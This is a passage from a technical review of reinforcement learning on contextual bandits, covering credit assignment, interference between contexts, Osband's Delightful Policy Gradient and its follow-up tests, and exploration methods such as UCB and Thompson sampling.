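An agent can also learn from the full return, the sum of the rewards from the current action onward, instead of bootstrapping. REINFORCE can do this. In a chained bandit, the return after an action is r + L, where r is the action's immediate reward and L is the sum of the later rewards. If the policy stays fixed during the episode, L doesn't depend on the current action, so, like a baseline, it doesn't change the average update. However, it does add variance.

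The added variance can be large. If the agent in the example chooses at random, its reward has a variance of 0.0725 per round. The first action of a 100-round episode has 99 later rewards, so without discounting L has a variance of about 7.2 and a standard deviation of about 2.7. The advantage the agent needs to detect in A is only 0.15 in either direction. Reducing the standard error of an action's average return to that size would take about 320 samples of the action, or about 14 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In the one-step version, with fixed payoffs and a correct baseline, a single sample gives the exact advantage.

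A baseline can remove the average of L but not its fluctuations. An agent can replace L with an estimated value, but then it has to learn the large constant. If one algorithm beats another on a chained bandit, it may just be better at handling irrelevant future rewards.

### Credit among the components of one action

Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, built a chained bandit to study structural credit assignment. In their Contextual-Decoupler, each action has two components, a₀ and a₁, and each component takes one of N values. The context consists of a target for each component, τ₀ and τ₁, and a bit c that says which component is active. The environment draws all three at random at every step. Writing 1[·] for 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

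R = 1[a_c = τ_c] − 1[a_c ≠ τ_c] − 0.1 × 1[a₁₋c ≠ 0].

The agent gains 1 if the active component matches its target and loses 1 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.1 if the inactive component is not zero. The agent receives only the total, but the experimenter knows which component produced most of the reward and can check how the agent divides the credit.

Flavin and Sen compared versions of PPO on a task with five choices for each action component, training each version for 100,000 steps with 16 random seeds. Ordinary PPO estimates one value per context. The other versions use a factored critic, a network that estimates both the context's value and a separate advantage for each action component. Ordinary PPO finished with an average total reward of 6.7 per episode, compared with 82 to 89 for the versions with factored critics.

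Most of this improvement came from changing the estimate of the context's value, not from dividing credit between the components. Two of the factored versions still gave both components the same advantage, and they scored 82.3 and 85.3. Giving more weight to the component that mattered more added only another 2 to 4 points, although the best version of these weights identified the active component well, with a correlation of about 0.97 with the right answer.

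Flavin and Sen attribute ordinary PPO's failure to noise from the active component, whose gains and losses of 1 obscure the 0.1 penalty on the inactive one. This can't be the whole explanation. The reward is at most 1 per step, so a score of 89 means that episodes last at least 89 steps and that ordinary PPO earned less than 0.08 per step. An agent that ignored the penalty but always got the active component right would earn at least 0.9 per step. Ordinary PPO must have got the active component wrong more than 40% of the time.

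The chain may cause part of the 77-point gap. Flavin and Sen describe the task as a bandit with discounting, and they used γ = 0.99 in most of their environments. With that discount factor, the irrelevant constant in an endless chain is 99 for a perfect agent, or 990 times the penalty. If the critic's estimate lags as the policy improves, the error enters the advantage of both components. Repeating the comparison with γ = 0 would show how much of the gap is due to the components.

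### Credit in a team that acts in turn

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit to isolate credit assignment in a team. The members act in a fixed order, each sees the earlier members' actions, and all share one reward at the end.

In this method, a member's credit is the change its action makes in the team's expected reward, like the token-level advantage in the two-token example. Part of the credit comes directly from the member's own contribution, and part comes indirectly from its influence on later members.

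A small example shows why both direct and indirect credit matter. The first member chooses left or right with equal probability. Left adds 0.2 to the reward and right adds nothing. The second member adds 1 if it succeeds, which it does 30% of the time after left and 70% after right. The direct credit for left is 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, but the indirect credit is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The total is −0.1, so left is the worse choice even though its direct credit is positive.

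COSAC estimates these credits by fitting a simple reward model to a batch of attempts. In its basic form, the model adds up a separate contribution from each member. COSAC then samples actions that later members might have taken and scores them with the model, so it needs no extra rewards from the environment.

In the bandit, Deshmukh and colleagues could calculate the exact credits and measure errors in the estimates directly. With 16 members and a reward that was a sum of separate contributions, COSAC's mean squared error was about 30 times lower than that of MA-GRPO, which gives every member the same credit. The effect on learning was smaller. With ten members, average normalized regret was 0.102 for COSAC and 0.125 for MA-GRPO. With two members, MA-GRPO's regret was slightly lower, at 0.116 against COSAC's 0.125.

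COSAC's results also depend on whether its reward model suits the task. In one game, two members earn +1 if their choices are both even or both odd, and −1 otherwise. This reward cannot be written as a sum of each member's separate contribution. The basic model had a regret of 0.144, worse than MA-GRPO's 0.104, but adding terms for pairs of actions reduced the regret to 0.084. A failure of the basic method in this game would therefore be weak evidence against individual credit in general.

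The task has one step for the team as a whole, but within the team, one member's choice changes what the next member does, as in any sequential problem. Deshmukh and colleagues varied how strongly later members responded to earlier ones. When later members did not respond systematically, leaving out the indirect credit did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. When they responded strongly, the full method did better. The bandit therefore removes changes in the outside world between actions, but not all the effects of actions on later actions.

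In tests with teams of four language-model agents on ten programming tasks, COSAC reduced average training regret by 61% compared with MA-GRPO, but a single task accounted for most of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%.

### Interference between contexts

Because a neural network shares weights between contexts, learning in one context can change its behavior in another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can nearly stop learning even in a tiny bandit with as many actions as contexts. In each context, one action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Rewards are immediate and noiseless, and learning involves no bootstrapping.

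The agent gives each action a score in each context and chooses actions with higher scores more often. Each score is the sum of a weight specific to that context and a bias that all contexts share. With two contexts, raising the bias toward action 1 helps in the first context and hurts in the second.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the right action in the two contexts. Schaul and colleagues derive how p₂ changes when the agent follows the exact policy gradient in small steps:

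rate of change of p₂ = 2p₂²(1 − p₂)² − p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂).

In the formula for p₂, the first term is how much the agent improves in the second context by learning from it, and the other is how much it gets worse there by learning from the first. The formula for p₁ is the same with the contexts swapped. If p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1, the rate for p₂ is 0.0162 − 0.0225 = −0.0063, so the agent gets worse in the second context while it improves in the first.

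Two changes to the set-up, made one at a time, show what causes this.

| Set-up, at p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1 | Rate for p₁ | Rate for p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias, learning from rewards | +0.1025 | −0.0063 |
| No shared bias, learning from rewards | +0.0625 | +0.0081 |
| Shared bias, learning from labels | +0.0250 | +0.1170 |

Only the signs in the last row can be compared with the other rows, because learning from labels follows a different objective. Interference through the shared bias therefore makes p₂ fall only if the agent is also learning from its own choices. As with the digits, the agent learns little from rewards in a context where it is rarely right, so the updates from the first context dominate.

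Once the agent has mastered the first context, the updates from that context become very small, and the agent can start learning the second. By then p₂ may be so low that rewards there are very rare. The learning curve then plateaus, sometimes for a very long time, before it rises again. With eight contexts, Schaul and colleagues found that agents often learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The plateaus largely disappeared with separate networks, with labels, or when the agent chose its training actions uniformly at random.

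Such a plateau looks much like a failure of exploration, or like a network that is too small to learn all the contexts. Averaging over many runs may hide it, because the plateaus come at different times. Detecting plateaus reliably therefore requires plotting individual runs, preferably with a separate curve for each context. Schaul and colleagues also caution that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning, perhaps because common techniques already reduce them.

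Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, repeated the experiment with five contexts and five actions. Each context had a different right action, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, while the wrong actions gave it with probability 0.2. With shared biases, the agent took on average about 400 times as long to learn its last context as its first. With a separate network for each context, it took only about twice as long. The separate networks are an important control because one context has to come last even without interference.

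He then trained a meta-learner, a recurrent network that practised on a very large number of such bandits, each with new right actions. Afterwards its weights stayed fixed, and it learned a new bandit within about 100 rounds by remembering the contexts, actions and rewards. It took 4.3 times as long to learn the last context as the first, compared with 3.9 times for separate meta-learners. The interference had almost vanished, so the task does not inevitably cause it.

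The meta-learner had learned from the practice bandits that the right action in one context doesn't help predict the right action in another. It had to acquire this advantage through training, and early in that training it suffered from interference too. It is less clear how much the network's design contributed. In two regression experiments, Rabinowitz trained the same recurrent network in the ordinary way and found that the design didn't explain the difference, but he describes no such control for the bandit.

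Actions in a bandit also have delayed consequences when the agent is a meta-learner. An action in round 3 can improve the agent's choices in round 50, so training it for total reward over the whole episode encourages early exploration. Its memory acts as a state that its actions change. Ending the episode after one action would prevent the agent from using what it learned in earlier rounds, which is the ability the experiment was meant to test.

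More recent work suggests that interference also affects language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, where each whole answer is in effect one action. One experiment used just one hard problem and one easy one. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly alongside an unrelated easy problem than on its own. An equally easy but related problem slowed learning much less.

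Training on the hard problem alone is the equivalent of the separate-network control here, so the result fits Schaul and colleagues' explanation well. The result comes from only one pair of problems, but a larger experiment also supports the explanation. When Qu and colleagues mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones, the model improved faster on the hard set at first, then levelled off below what it reached when trained on the hard problems alone. To fix this, they show the model the beginning of a correct solution to some copies of each hard problem. The model then finds some right answers itself, and what it learns carries over to the copies without the hint.

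### Controls that separate the causes

A correctly built one-step test separates action selection from delay, but an agent can still fail it for other reasons. An agent that fails the MNIST bandit may be unable to tell a 4 from a 9, which is a problem of representation. It may also have stopped trying the right label, be changing the wrong weights, or be losing what it learned about one digit as it learns another. The diagnostic ladder narrows down the step at which trouble starts, but separating causes within the bandit requires further controls.

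| Suspected cause | Control | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Future rewards | End each episode after one action and set γ to 0 | The agent improves |
| Representation | Replace each image with a code that identifies its context | The agent learns from the codes but not from the images |
| Exploration | Train on actions chosen uniformly at random | The agent learns from these data but not from its own |
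| Structural credit assignment | Keep the network and the data, but calculate the exact gradient | The agent learns with the exact gradient but not with its own rule |
| Interference | Train a separate network for each context | The long gaps between learning one context and the next disappear |

Most of these controls change more than one thing. Random actions solve the exploration problem, but they also break the link between the agent's performance and its data, which is one of the two factors that produce the plateaus. Replacing images with codes makes recognition trivial, but it also reduces the number of weights that contexts share. An exact gradient removes sampling noise as well as errors in the credit rule, so a fair comparison also needs an ordinary gradient estimate from the same samples.

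It therefore helps to combine controls, as Schaul and colleagues did with their tiny bandit. If an agent fails with a shared network and its own data, the experimenter can change the network, the data, or both. If separate networks alone fix the problem, interference is the likely cause. If separate networks still fail on the agent's own data but succeed on random data, the problem is more likely exploration.

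Using a separate network for each context works well when the contexts are simple codes. With images of digits, it would reveal the answer, because someone has to know the digit to choose the network, and each network then has only one label to learn. A better control for images is to keep the shared network and train it on a fixed set of random choices, while tracking each digit separately. If the plateaus disappear, the data the agent collected were part of the cause, but this test doesn't show whether interference or poor exploration made those data uninformative.

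## Do findings from one-step tests carry over to sequential tasks?

Even when a one-step test correctly identifies the better of two learning rules on a bandit, that rule may not be better in longer episodes. For example, Zhang, Tang and Koyejo's synthetic gradients worked in mazes only with a schedule that was not needed on the MNIST bandit. The most direct way to find out whether a bandit result carries over is to test it on sequential tasks.

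In *Delightful Policy Gradient* (March 2026), Ian Osband, who was first author on the Behaviour Suite paper, used the MNIST bandit to work out why a new learning rule helps, then tried the rule on a text task for Transformers and on simulated robots. Follow-up papers and an outside rerun have since found some settings where the result holds and others where it fails.

### Weighting by advantage and surprisal

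Ordinary policy gradient weights each update by the advantage U of the sampled action, however likely that action was. Osband's rule also uses the action's surprisal, ℓ = −ln π(a | x), which is large for an action the policy rarely takes. He calls the product Uℓ "delight" and passes it through a sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to get a factor between 0 and 1:

Δw = α σ(Uℓ/η) U ∂ ln π(a | x)/∂w.

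The temperature η controls how sharply the factor changes, and Osband keeps it at 1. With an advantage of +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure, the rule has the following effect.

| Sampled action | Probability | Surprisal | Sigmoid factor | Ordinary weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare success | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.91 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| Rare failure | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.09 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
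| Common success | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.51 | +0.50 | +0.26 |
| Common failure | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.49 | −0.50 | −0.24 |

The reasoning is that a policy that already avoids an action gains little from seeing it fail again, whereas a rare success provides new information. The rule therefore almost ignores rare failures. It has a milder effect on successes, for which the factor is always between 0.5 and 1, so a rare success counts at most twice as much as a common one with the same advantage.

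A baseline leaves the average policy gradient update unchanged, but the sigmoid factor changes it. The rule is deliberately biased, so Osband needed evidence that the bias is useful.

### Two reference directions on the MNIST bandit

The agent in Osband's bandit gets a reward of 1 for naming the right digit and 0 otherwise. Its network has two layers of 100 units and learns from batches of 100 images. Osband averaged the results over 100 seeds.

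The agent never sees the labels, but the experimenter can use them to calculate what an ideal update would look like. Let p be the probability that the network gives the right label for an image, and let v be the gradient of ln p. Osband computed two reference directions for each batch:

- the policy-gradient reference, which adds up p × v over the images and is the update that ordinary policy gradient would make without sampling noise;
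- the cross-entropy reference, which adds up v with equal weights and is the update that supervised training would make.

The new rule learned faster than ordinary policy gradient and closed about half the gap to supervised training. All methods used the same network and optimizer. The new rule still did better when Osband changed the learning rate, batch size, network width or baseline. He also tried an entropy bonus, a common way to stop a policy from becoming certain too early, but no setting did as well as the new rule.

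### Less noise or a different direction

The rule might produce this result by reducing the noise in each update, as a good baseline does, or by improving the direction of the average update. Osband distinguished between these explanations by varying the number of actions the agent samples for each image.

Averaging over more samples reduces the noise but does not change the average direction. As the number of samples grows, ordinary policy gradient therefore approaches its reference direction, and its error after 10,000 steps approaches the error from following that direction exactly. A rule that only reduced noise would not be expected to beat that limit, but the new rule did with all four baselines Osband tried. With a baseline calculated from the network's confidence, one sample per image was enough to match the limit.

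Osband also measured the angle between each method's updates and the two references. With one sample per image, the new rule was closer to both. With 100 samples, its lead shrank when measured against the policy-gradient reference, because little noise was left to remove, but remained when measured against the cross-entropy reference. The rule thus reduces noise and changes the direction of the updates, but only the change of direction matters once samples are plentiful.

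A case with two contexts shows where the change of direction comes from. Suppose the agent chooses the right action with probability 0.9 in an easy context and 0.1 in a hard one. Supervised training gives the two gradients equal weight, and ordinary policy gradient weights them by p, or 9 to 1. With a baseline of zero, only successes cause updates, and the new rule's weight is

p σ(−ln p) = p / (1 + p).

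This is 0.474 for the easy context and 0.091 for the hard one, a ratio of about 5.2 to 1. If the two gradients are at right angles and equally long, the cosine of the angle to the supervised direction is

(9 + 1) / √((9² + 1²) × 2) ≈ 0.78

for ordinary policy gradient and about 0.83 for the new rule.

Equal lengths are a simplification. If the policy is a table of scores and the wrong actions are all equally likely, the length of v is proportional to 1 − p, so the hard context's gradient is nine times as long as the easy one's. Ordinary policy gradient then moves both contexts by the same amount, whereas supervised training moves the hard one nine times as far. The cosine now rises from 0.78 to 0.92, a larger improvement than with equal lengths. *Delightful Policy Gradient* claims that an image the network gets right 99% of the time receives more "gradient budget" than one it gets right half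 the time. This is true of the weight p, but the update for the nearly solved image is still much smaller because its v is much shorter.

A later paper, *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, describes the same change as a new objective. If p is the probability of success in a context, ordinary policy gradient maximizes the sum of p over the contexts, and supervised training maximizes the sum of ln p. With a zero baseline, the new rule maximizes the sum of ln(1 + p). This function is only slightly curved between 0 and 1, so the correction is limited. For contexts with success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the rule reduces the ratio of their weights from 99:1 to about 50:1. An agent that almost never succeeds in a context still learns very little from it.

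### The two propositions

Osband proved a version of each effect for policies that are tables of scores, with no neural network.

His first proposition concerns noise in a single context. It assumes that there are at least three actions, that one earns 1 and the others earn 0, that the wrong actions are all equally likely, and that the baseline is strictly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the new rule's average update points in the same direction as that of ordinary policy gradient, for any temperature. Its variance perpendicular to that direction is smaller by a factor of w², where w is the sigmoid factor for a wrong action.

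Part of this reduction comes from making every update smaller, so a fair comparison has to consider only direction. Osband made this comparison with 100 actions and a baseline of 0.5. The new rule's cosine falls short of a perfect 1 by about 4% as much as ordinary policy gradient's when the policy is right half the time, and by about 1% as much when it is right 90% of the time. Both gaps disappear as the batch grows. If the wrong actions are not equally likely, the rule still suppresses noise from rare failures, but its average direction is slightly off.

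The second proposition assumes two contexts with different success probabilities, gradients at right angles, a zero baseline and a temperature above 0.5. Under these conditions, the new rule's average update is strictly closer in direction to the cross-entropy reference than ordinary policy gradient's, even with unlimited data. The proof follows the calculation above. The sigmoid factor brings the ratio of the weights closer to 1 without taking it past 1, and the cosine is highest when the ratio is exactly 1. Osband extends the result to any number of contexts.

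An update closer to the supervised direction does not guarantee faster learning. For a small step of fixed length, the ordinary policy gradient gives the largest immediate increase in the average success rate. The new rule gives a smaller immediate increase but makes more progress on harder contexts, which speeds up learning only over many steps. Osband therefore also ran a simulation with 100 separate contexts and exact gradients, and learning was faster with the new rule.

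The second proposition assumes orthogonal gradients, which don't interfere with each other, so it doesn't cover the interference that shared weights can cause. A network that processes images always has some interference, so the MNIST result is evidence that the effect persists despite it, at least in that network.

### Token Reversal

Osband then moved to Token Reversal, in which a small Transformer reads H tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size M and has to write them in reverse order. The standard setting, H = 10 and M = 2, has 1,024 possible outputs. One version of the reward gives credit for every correct token, and a harder version gives credit only for the tokens before the first mistake.

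He compared the new rule with REINFORCE, PPO and PMPO, which sorts samples by whether they beat the baseline and ignores how likely they were. He tuned PPO and PMPO and used 30 seeds. At their best settings, PPO's regret was about 0.03 and PMPO's about 0.08, while the new rule's was less than 0.01. When he increased H or M with a fixed training budget, the other methods' performance fell sharply beyond a certain difficulty, while the new rule's declined more gradually. The new rule also had the lowest error in all eight variants of the task, which included copying the input and swapping its two symbols.

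These are large gains, but Token Reversal is sequential only in a limited sense. The whole output is in effect one action in a contextual bandit, like a language model's response to a prompt. Each position has a single right token that doesn't depend on what the agent has written so far, much as each image has a single right label. Unlike in Deep Sea, the agent never has to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later. Token Reversal therefore tests whether the finding holds with a much larger set of actions and harder structural credit assignment, but it gives little evidence about tasks where actions change the world.

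*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, one of the follow-up papers, points out that PPO is identical to ordinary policy gradient in the paper's version of this task, because the agent makes only one update with each new batch and PPO's clipping never takes effect. So a method that beats PPO there has only been shown to beat ordinary policy gradient.

### Simulated robots

The DeepMind Control Suite is a better test of transfer, because every action moves the simulated body. In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband used 28 of its environments, with 10 million steps and three seeds for each. The paper's method matched or beat the best of the other methods in most environments and was never the worst. PPO collapsed on a humanoid running task, and REINFORCE failed on a one-legged hopping task. The paper's method found a working gait for the humanoid, while the others levelled off.

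Three seeds are too few to establish a difference on any one task, because one lucky run can determine the result. The pattern over 84 runs is better evidence. The new rule also had the lowest average regret when Osband added two strong methods from other codebases, which their developers had tuned extensively.

All of his own methods shared a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. The critic uses bootstrapping and learns from stored data, and the new rule takes its advantages as given, so the critic does the temporal credit assignment. The results support using the new weights once something else supplies reasonable advantages, which is about as much as we could expect to learn about longer tasks from a one-step task. They are not evidence that the rule helps trace a late reward back to its cause.

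The rule itself also changes when actions are continuous. A robot's action is a set of numbers, such as forces at the joints, and the policy gives it a probability density that can exceed 1, which makes its surprisal negative. Suppose a policy draws a force from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the most likely force has an advantage of +1. The density is about 4, the surprisal is about −1.4, and the sigmoid factor is 0.2. If the programmer measures force in units ten times smaller, the standard deviation becomes 1 and the factor becomes 0.71. This problem doesn't arise in a choice among ten digits, which has no units. Osband limited the log-density to between −10 and 10, which was enough in his experiments, and he suggests rescaling delight when the actions have very different scales.

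He left several questions open, including whether the rule always converges and whether it helps with sparse rewards, learning only from stored data, or large-scale language-model training.

### Convergence, and a case where the rule fails

Two months later, *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studied how policies converge from "corners", where they are almost certain of the wrong action. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. The third action lowers the average reward to 0.875, which gives the second a small positive advantage. Ordinary policy gradient changes each action's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This is 0.0025 for the best action and 0.0238 for the second-best, so the policy becomes even more likely to choose the second. With the new rule, the changes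 are about 0.0013 and 0.0002. The rule gives the third action's failures almost no weight, so the best action's score now rises faster than the second's.

Mei and Osband prove that this happens near any such corner if the best action is not too rare compared with the other alternatives. In their simulations, as the gap between the best and second-best rewards shrank, the time ordinary policy gradient needed to escape grew faster than 1/gap. With the new rule, it grew nearly in proportion to 1/gap.

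They also argue that the rule converges to the best policy in bandits and in MDPs small enough for a table, if the advantages are exact and the agent keeps reaching every state. This would be the most general form of transfer from one step to many, but the proof has a gap. The proof assumes that the policies near a corner that still move the wrong way form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy would have no chance of being one of them. But if the three probabilities above are 0.0001, 0.95 and 0.0499, the second action still gains on the best one, as it does for every policy close to this one. The conclusion may be right, since the policy could escape later, but this step needs a different argument.

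On the MNIST bandit, Mei and Osband first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for up to 10,000 steps, and then trained it with rewards for another 10,000. The new rule's final error was about the same however long the bad training had lasted, while ordinary policy gradient's final error was higher after longer bad training.

They also constructed a case in which the new rule does worse. There are two equally likely contexts, and a single shared weight gives action 1 the same probability p in both. Action 1 earns 10 in the first context and −100 in the second, and the other action earns nothing. The average reward is −45p, so the best choice is p = 0, which ordinary policy gradient reaches. The new rule settles at about p = 0.116, where the average reward is about −5.2. As action 1 becomes rare, the rule gives little weight to the loss of 100, which counts as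 a rare failure, but keeps raising p because the gain of 10 counts as a rare success.

Mei and Osband present this task as an MDP, but only one of the agent's actions matters, so it is really a contextual bandit. A good result on one bandit may therefore not carry over even to another bandit. The MNIST version could not have revealed the problem, because every mistake carries the same penalty and the network can tell the contexts apart.

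### Learning from out-of-date policies

Large training systems often collect data with copies of the policy, called actors, that are some updates behind. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* simulates this on the MNIST bandit with an actor 1,000 updates behind. Uncorrected policy gradient learned nothing and stayed at 90% error. Importance weighting, which corrects for the difference between the old and current policies, reduced the error to about 8%. The paper's new rule reached about 2% without using the old policy's probabilities.

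A control experiment with a baseline of zero, where a wrong guess causes no update, helps to explain this. Uncorrected policy gradient did about as well as the new rule, and importance weighting did worse than no correction. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from learning too much from outdated failures. On this task, setting the baseline to zero could provide much of the new rule's benefit.

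The advantage carried over to Token Reversal. The new rule had lower error with actors up to 100 updates behind than the other methods had with actors one update behind. In another test, Osband slightly distorted the actors' probabilities, as can happen when different software generates the text and trains the model. The new rule's error stayed below 1%, while every other method's was above 30%, even though the others received the exact distorted probabilities. A final test combined old policies, occasional broken outputs, some random rewards and rare examples of perfect outputs. After 10,000 steps, the new rule had solved sequences of up to about 13 tokens, compared with 8 for PMPO, 5 for PPO and 3.5 for ordinary policy gradient.

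Osband chose each method's settings using 10 seeds and ran most of the single-problem tests on 30 new ones, which makes it less likely that tuning explains the gap. He describes all of these experiments as controlled diagnostics, and none used a real distributed system.

### Skipping most of the updates

In training, the backward pass (backpropagation) takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which produces the network's output. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* uses delight to choose which samples get a backward pass, since delight can be calculated from the forward pass alone.

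On MNIST, Osband kept only the 3% of samples with the highest delight and gave each an ordinary policy gradient update. The agent still learned faster than with ordinary policy gradient on all samples, and it nearly matched the full version of the new rule. Late in training, the kept samples were mostly images that the network got right without being certain. If a backward pass takes four times as much computation as a forward pass, the method needs about a sixth of the computation to reach 5% error. This estimate is calculated from the number of samples kept, and Osband did not measure running time.

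Keeping only some of the tokens also worked in Token Reversal, but the best share to keep depended on the task. With two symbols, keeping 3% of the tokens was enough to solve sequences of about 29 tokens, slightly longer than the 27-token sequences that the full rule solved. With large vocabularies, 3% was too strict, and keeping every token with positive delight worked better because the share kept then adjusts to the task.

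The same paper identifies an important weakness in the new rule. Suppose one slot machine always pays $1 and another pays $50 one time in a hundred, an average of 50 cents per play. The agent plays the second machine 1% of the time and uses its own average reward, $0.995, as the baseline. On the second machine, a win has an advantage of about +49 and a loss about −1. The average advantage is −0.495, so ordinary policy gradient correctly learns to avoid the machine. The new rule keeps the wins at full weight but multiplies the losses by about 0.01. This raises the average to +0.48, so the agent learns to play the worse machine more often.

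Osband reproduced this on MNIST by adding random noise to the reward whenever the agent answered "0". The new rule did better than ordinary policy gradient while the noise was small. It collapsed when the noise's standard deviation reached about 1, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, while ordinary policy gradient declined gradually. When he added the same noise to every answer, the two methods got worse together. The noisy version of the MNIST bandit in the Behaviour Suite also adds noise to every answer, so it probably would not have revealed the problem. Reward models and automatic checkers can easily be noisier on some answers than others, so this failure may matter in language-model training.

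### An outside rerun

Kaddour tested Osband's rule as a rival to his own Target Policy Optimization. His method trains the policy toward a target probability for each sampled action i,

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ exp(uᵢ),

where pᵢ is its old probability and uᵢ its standardized reward. The update disappears once the policy matches these targets. On the MNIST bandit, a right guess multiplies the odds of that label by about 28. A label with probability 0.1 therefore gets a target of 0.76. A wrong guess divides the odds of that particular label by 28.

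Over 20 seeds, Kaddour's method finished with an error of 2.9%, compared with 5.3% for policy gradient and 5.9% for GRPO. This version of GRPO samples only one label per image, so it can't compare answers to the same image and is close to ordinary policy gradient. Kaddour's method reached 5% error after 1,600 steps and Osband's rule after 2,200, while policy gradient was still above 5% after 10,000. The one-step part of Osband's finding held up in someone else's experiment.

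The results on Token Reversal were mixed. The table shows how many steps each method needed to reach 1% error on ten-token sequences, with credit for every correct token.

| Method | 2 symbols | 4 symbols | 8 symbols | 16 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour's method | 58 | 74 | 103 | 102 |
| GRPO | 904 | 141 | 124 | 148 |
| PPO | 872 | 181 | 191 | 259 |
| Osband's rule | 199 | 273 | 314 | 393 |

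Osband had found that his rule's lead grew with the size of the vocabulary. Here it beat PPO and GRPO with two symbols but was the slowest method with four or more. The training procedures differ, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Kaddour let PPO, GRPO and his own method learn from each batch several times, but Osband's rule only once, because it usually did worse with repeated passes. GRPO and Kaddour's method also scored eight possible tokens at each position. Because the table compares complete training procedures, it's hard to tell how much of each result comes from how a method weights its updates.

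When the agent received credit only up to its first mistake, Osband's rule did much better. Both it and Kaddour's method reached 1% error on all four tasks that Kaddour tried, while PPO and GRPO reached it on none.

The hardest version gives a single reward at the end, only if the whole sequence is right. The next table shows the percentage of sequences with a mistake after training, when every method was allowed 800 outputs per step.

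| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour's method | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 19.0 |
| GRPO | 9.6 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 38.6 | 62.1 | 66.2 | over 95 |
| Osband's rule | 47.7 | 69.4 | over 95 | over 95 |

The MNIST bandit is unlikely to reveal this failure, because success there is common. An untrained agent names the right digit in about 80 of 800 attempts. When the agent must output ten tokens, each one of two symbols, a random output is right once in 1,024 attempts on average, so nearly half of all batches of 800 contain no success. Osband's rule can't reweight a success that never happened, and it gives a rare success at most twice the weight of a common one with the same advantage. When one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, Kaddour's method multiplies its odds relative to the other seven by about 21, and the agent can safely reuse the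 batch.

The size of the failure varied between runs. At seven tokens, Osband's rule had an error of 33.8% with 100 outputs per step, lower than with 800. Kaddour raised the learning rate along with the batch size, and the higher rate may not have suited the rule. In other runs with a single final reward, he reports errors of 14% and 2% for the same rule. The failure is still a reason not to assume that an advantage on a bandit with frequent rewards will persist when rewards are rare, one of the questions Osband had left open.

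### Tests on larger models

The Transformers in Osband's two follow-up papers have about 100,000 parameters. He calls scale the central open question for his method of skipping updates.

Kaddour tested his own method on two language models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, but compared it only with GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, his method learned faster at first, but both ended with about 85 to 87% of the answers right. The difference was larger on a graph-colouring puzzle. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps, while Kaddour's method reached a score of about 0.96. With the smaller model, GRPO scored about 0.81 and Kaddour's method about 0.96.

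These results extend Kaddour's bandit finding to models more than ten thousand times larger than Osband's. But the model still gives one answer to one prompt, so the tasks test the finding on a much larger one-step problem, not on agents that act over many turns.

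## Does a contextual bandit test exploration?

An agent in a contextual bandit sees the reward only for the action it chose, so the task might seem to test exploration automatically. Whether it does depends on how the experimenter builds it. In some contextual bandits, a greedy agent learns the best policy without ever choosing an action for what it can learn. In others, it settles on a worse action and never recovers. (Neither kind tests deep exploration, which takes a planned sequence of actions, as in Deep Sea.)

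The simplest check is to run a greedy agent on the same task. If it does as well as agents that explore, a good score on that task is little evidence of good exploration.

The MNIST bandit is a fairly mild test by this standard. Suppose an agent could already tell the ten digits apart and kept a separate reward estimate for every pair of digit and label, starting at 0. In bsuite's version, a wrong label earns −1, which lowers the estimate for that label, so even a greedy agent tries a different label the next time it sees the digit. It finds the right one after at most nine mistakes per digit. A greedy agent gets stuck more easily when a worse action earns a fairly high reward, but here every wrong label earns the minimum.

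### Three ways to explore

The simplest method is ε-greedy. The agent picks a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. It keeps exploring at the same rate however much it has learned. In the first section's example with contexts A and B, choosing at random loses 0.25 per round on average. An agent with ε = 0.05 therefore loses 0.0125 per round on average, even after it has learned the best action in both contexts.

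Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods add a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated reward. In a plain bandit, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, give the score of action a at round t as

(average reward of a) + α √(ln t / N(a)),

where N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action and α sets how much it explores. Suppose that after 100 rounds, action 1 has earned an average of 0.40 in 5 tries and action 2 an average of 0.45 in 95 tries. With α = 1, the scores are about 1.36 and 0.67, so the agent tries action 1 again. LinUCB, the version for contextual bandits with linear rewards, uses the kind of bonus that OLIVIA used to choose tools.

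In Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over how good each action might be. Each round, it draws one value for every action from these distributions and takes the action with the highest draw. If the rewards in the example are all 0 or 1, and the agent starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, it picks action 1 a little over 40% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the agent explores less.

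The policy gradient agents in earlier sections use none of these methods. They explore only by sampling actions from their policy, so they explore less as the policy becomes more deterministic, even if it favors the wrong action.

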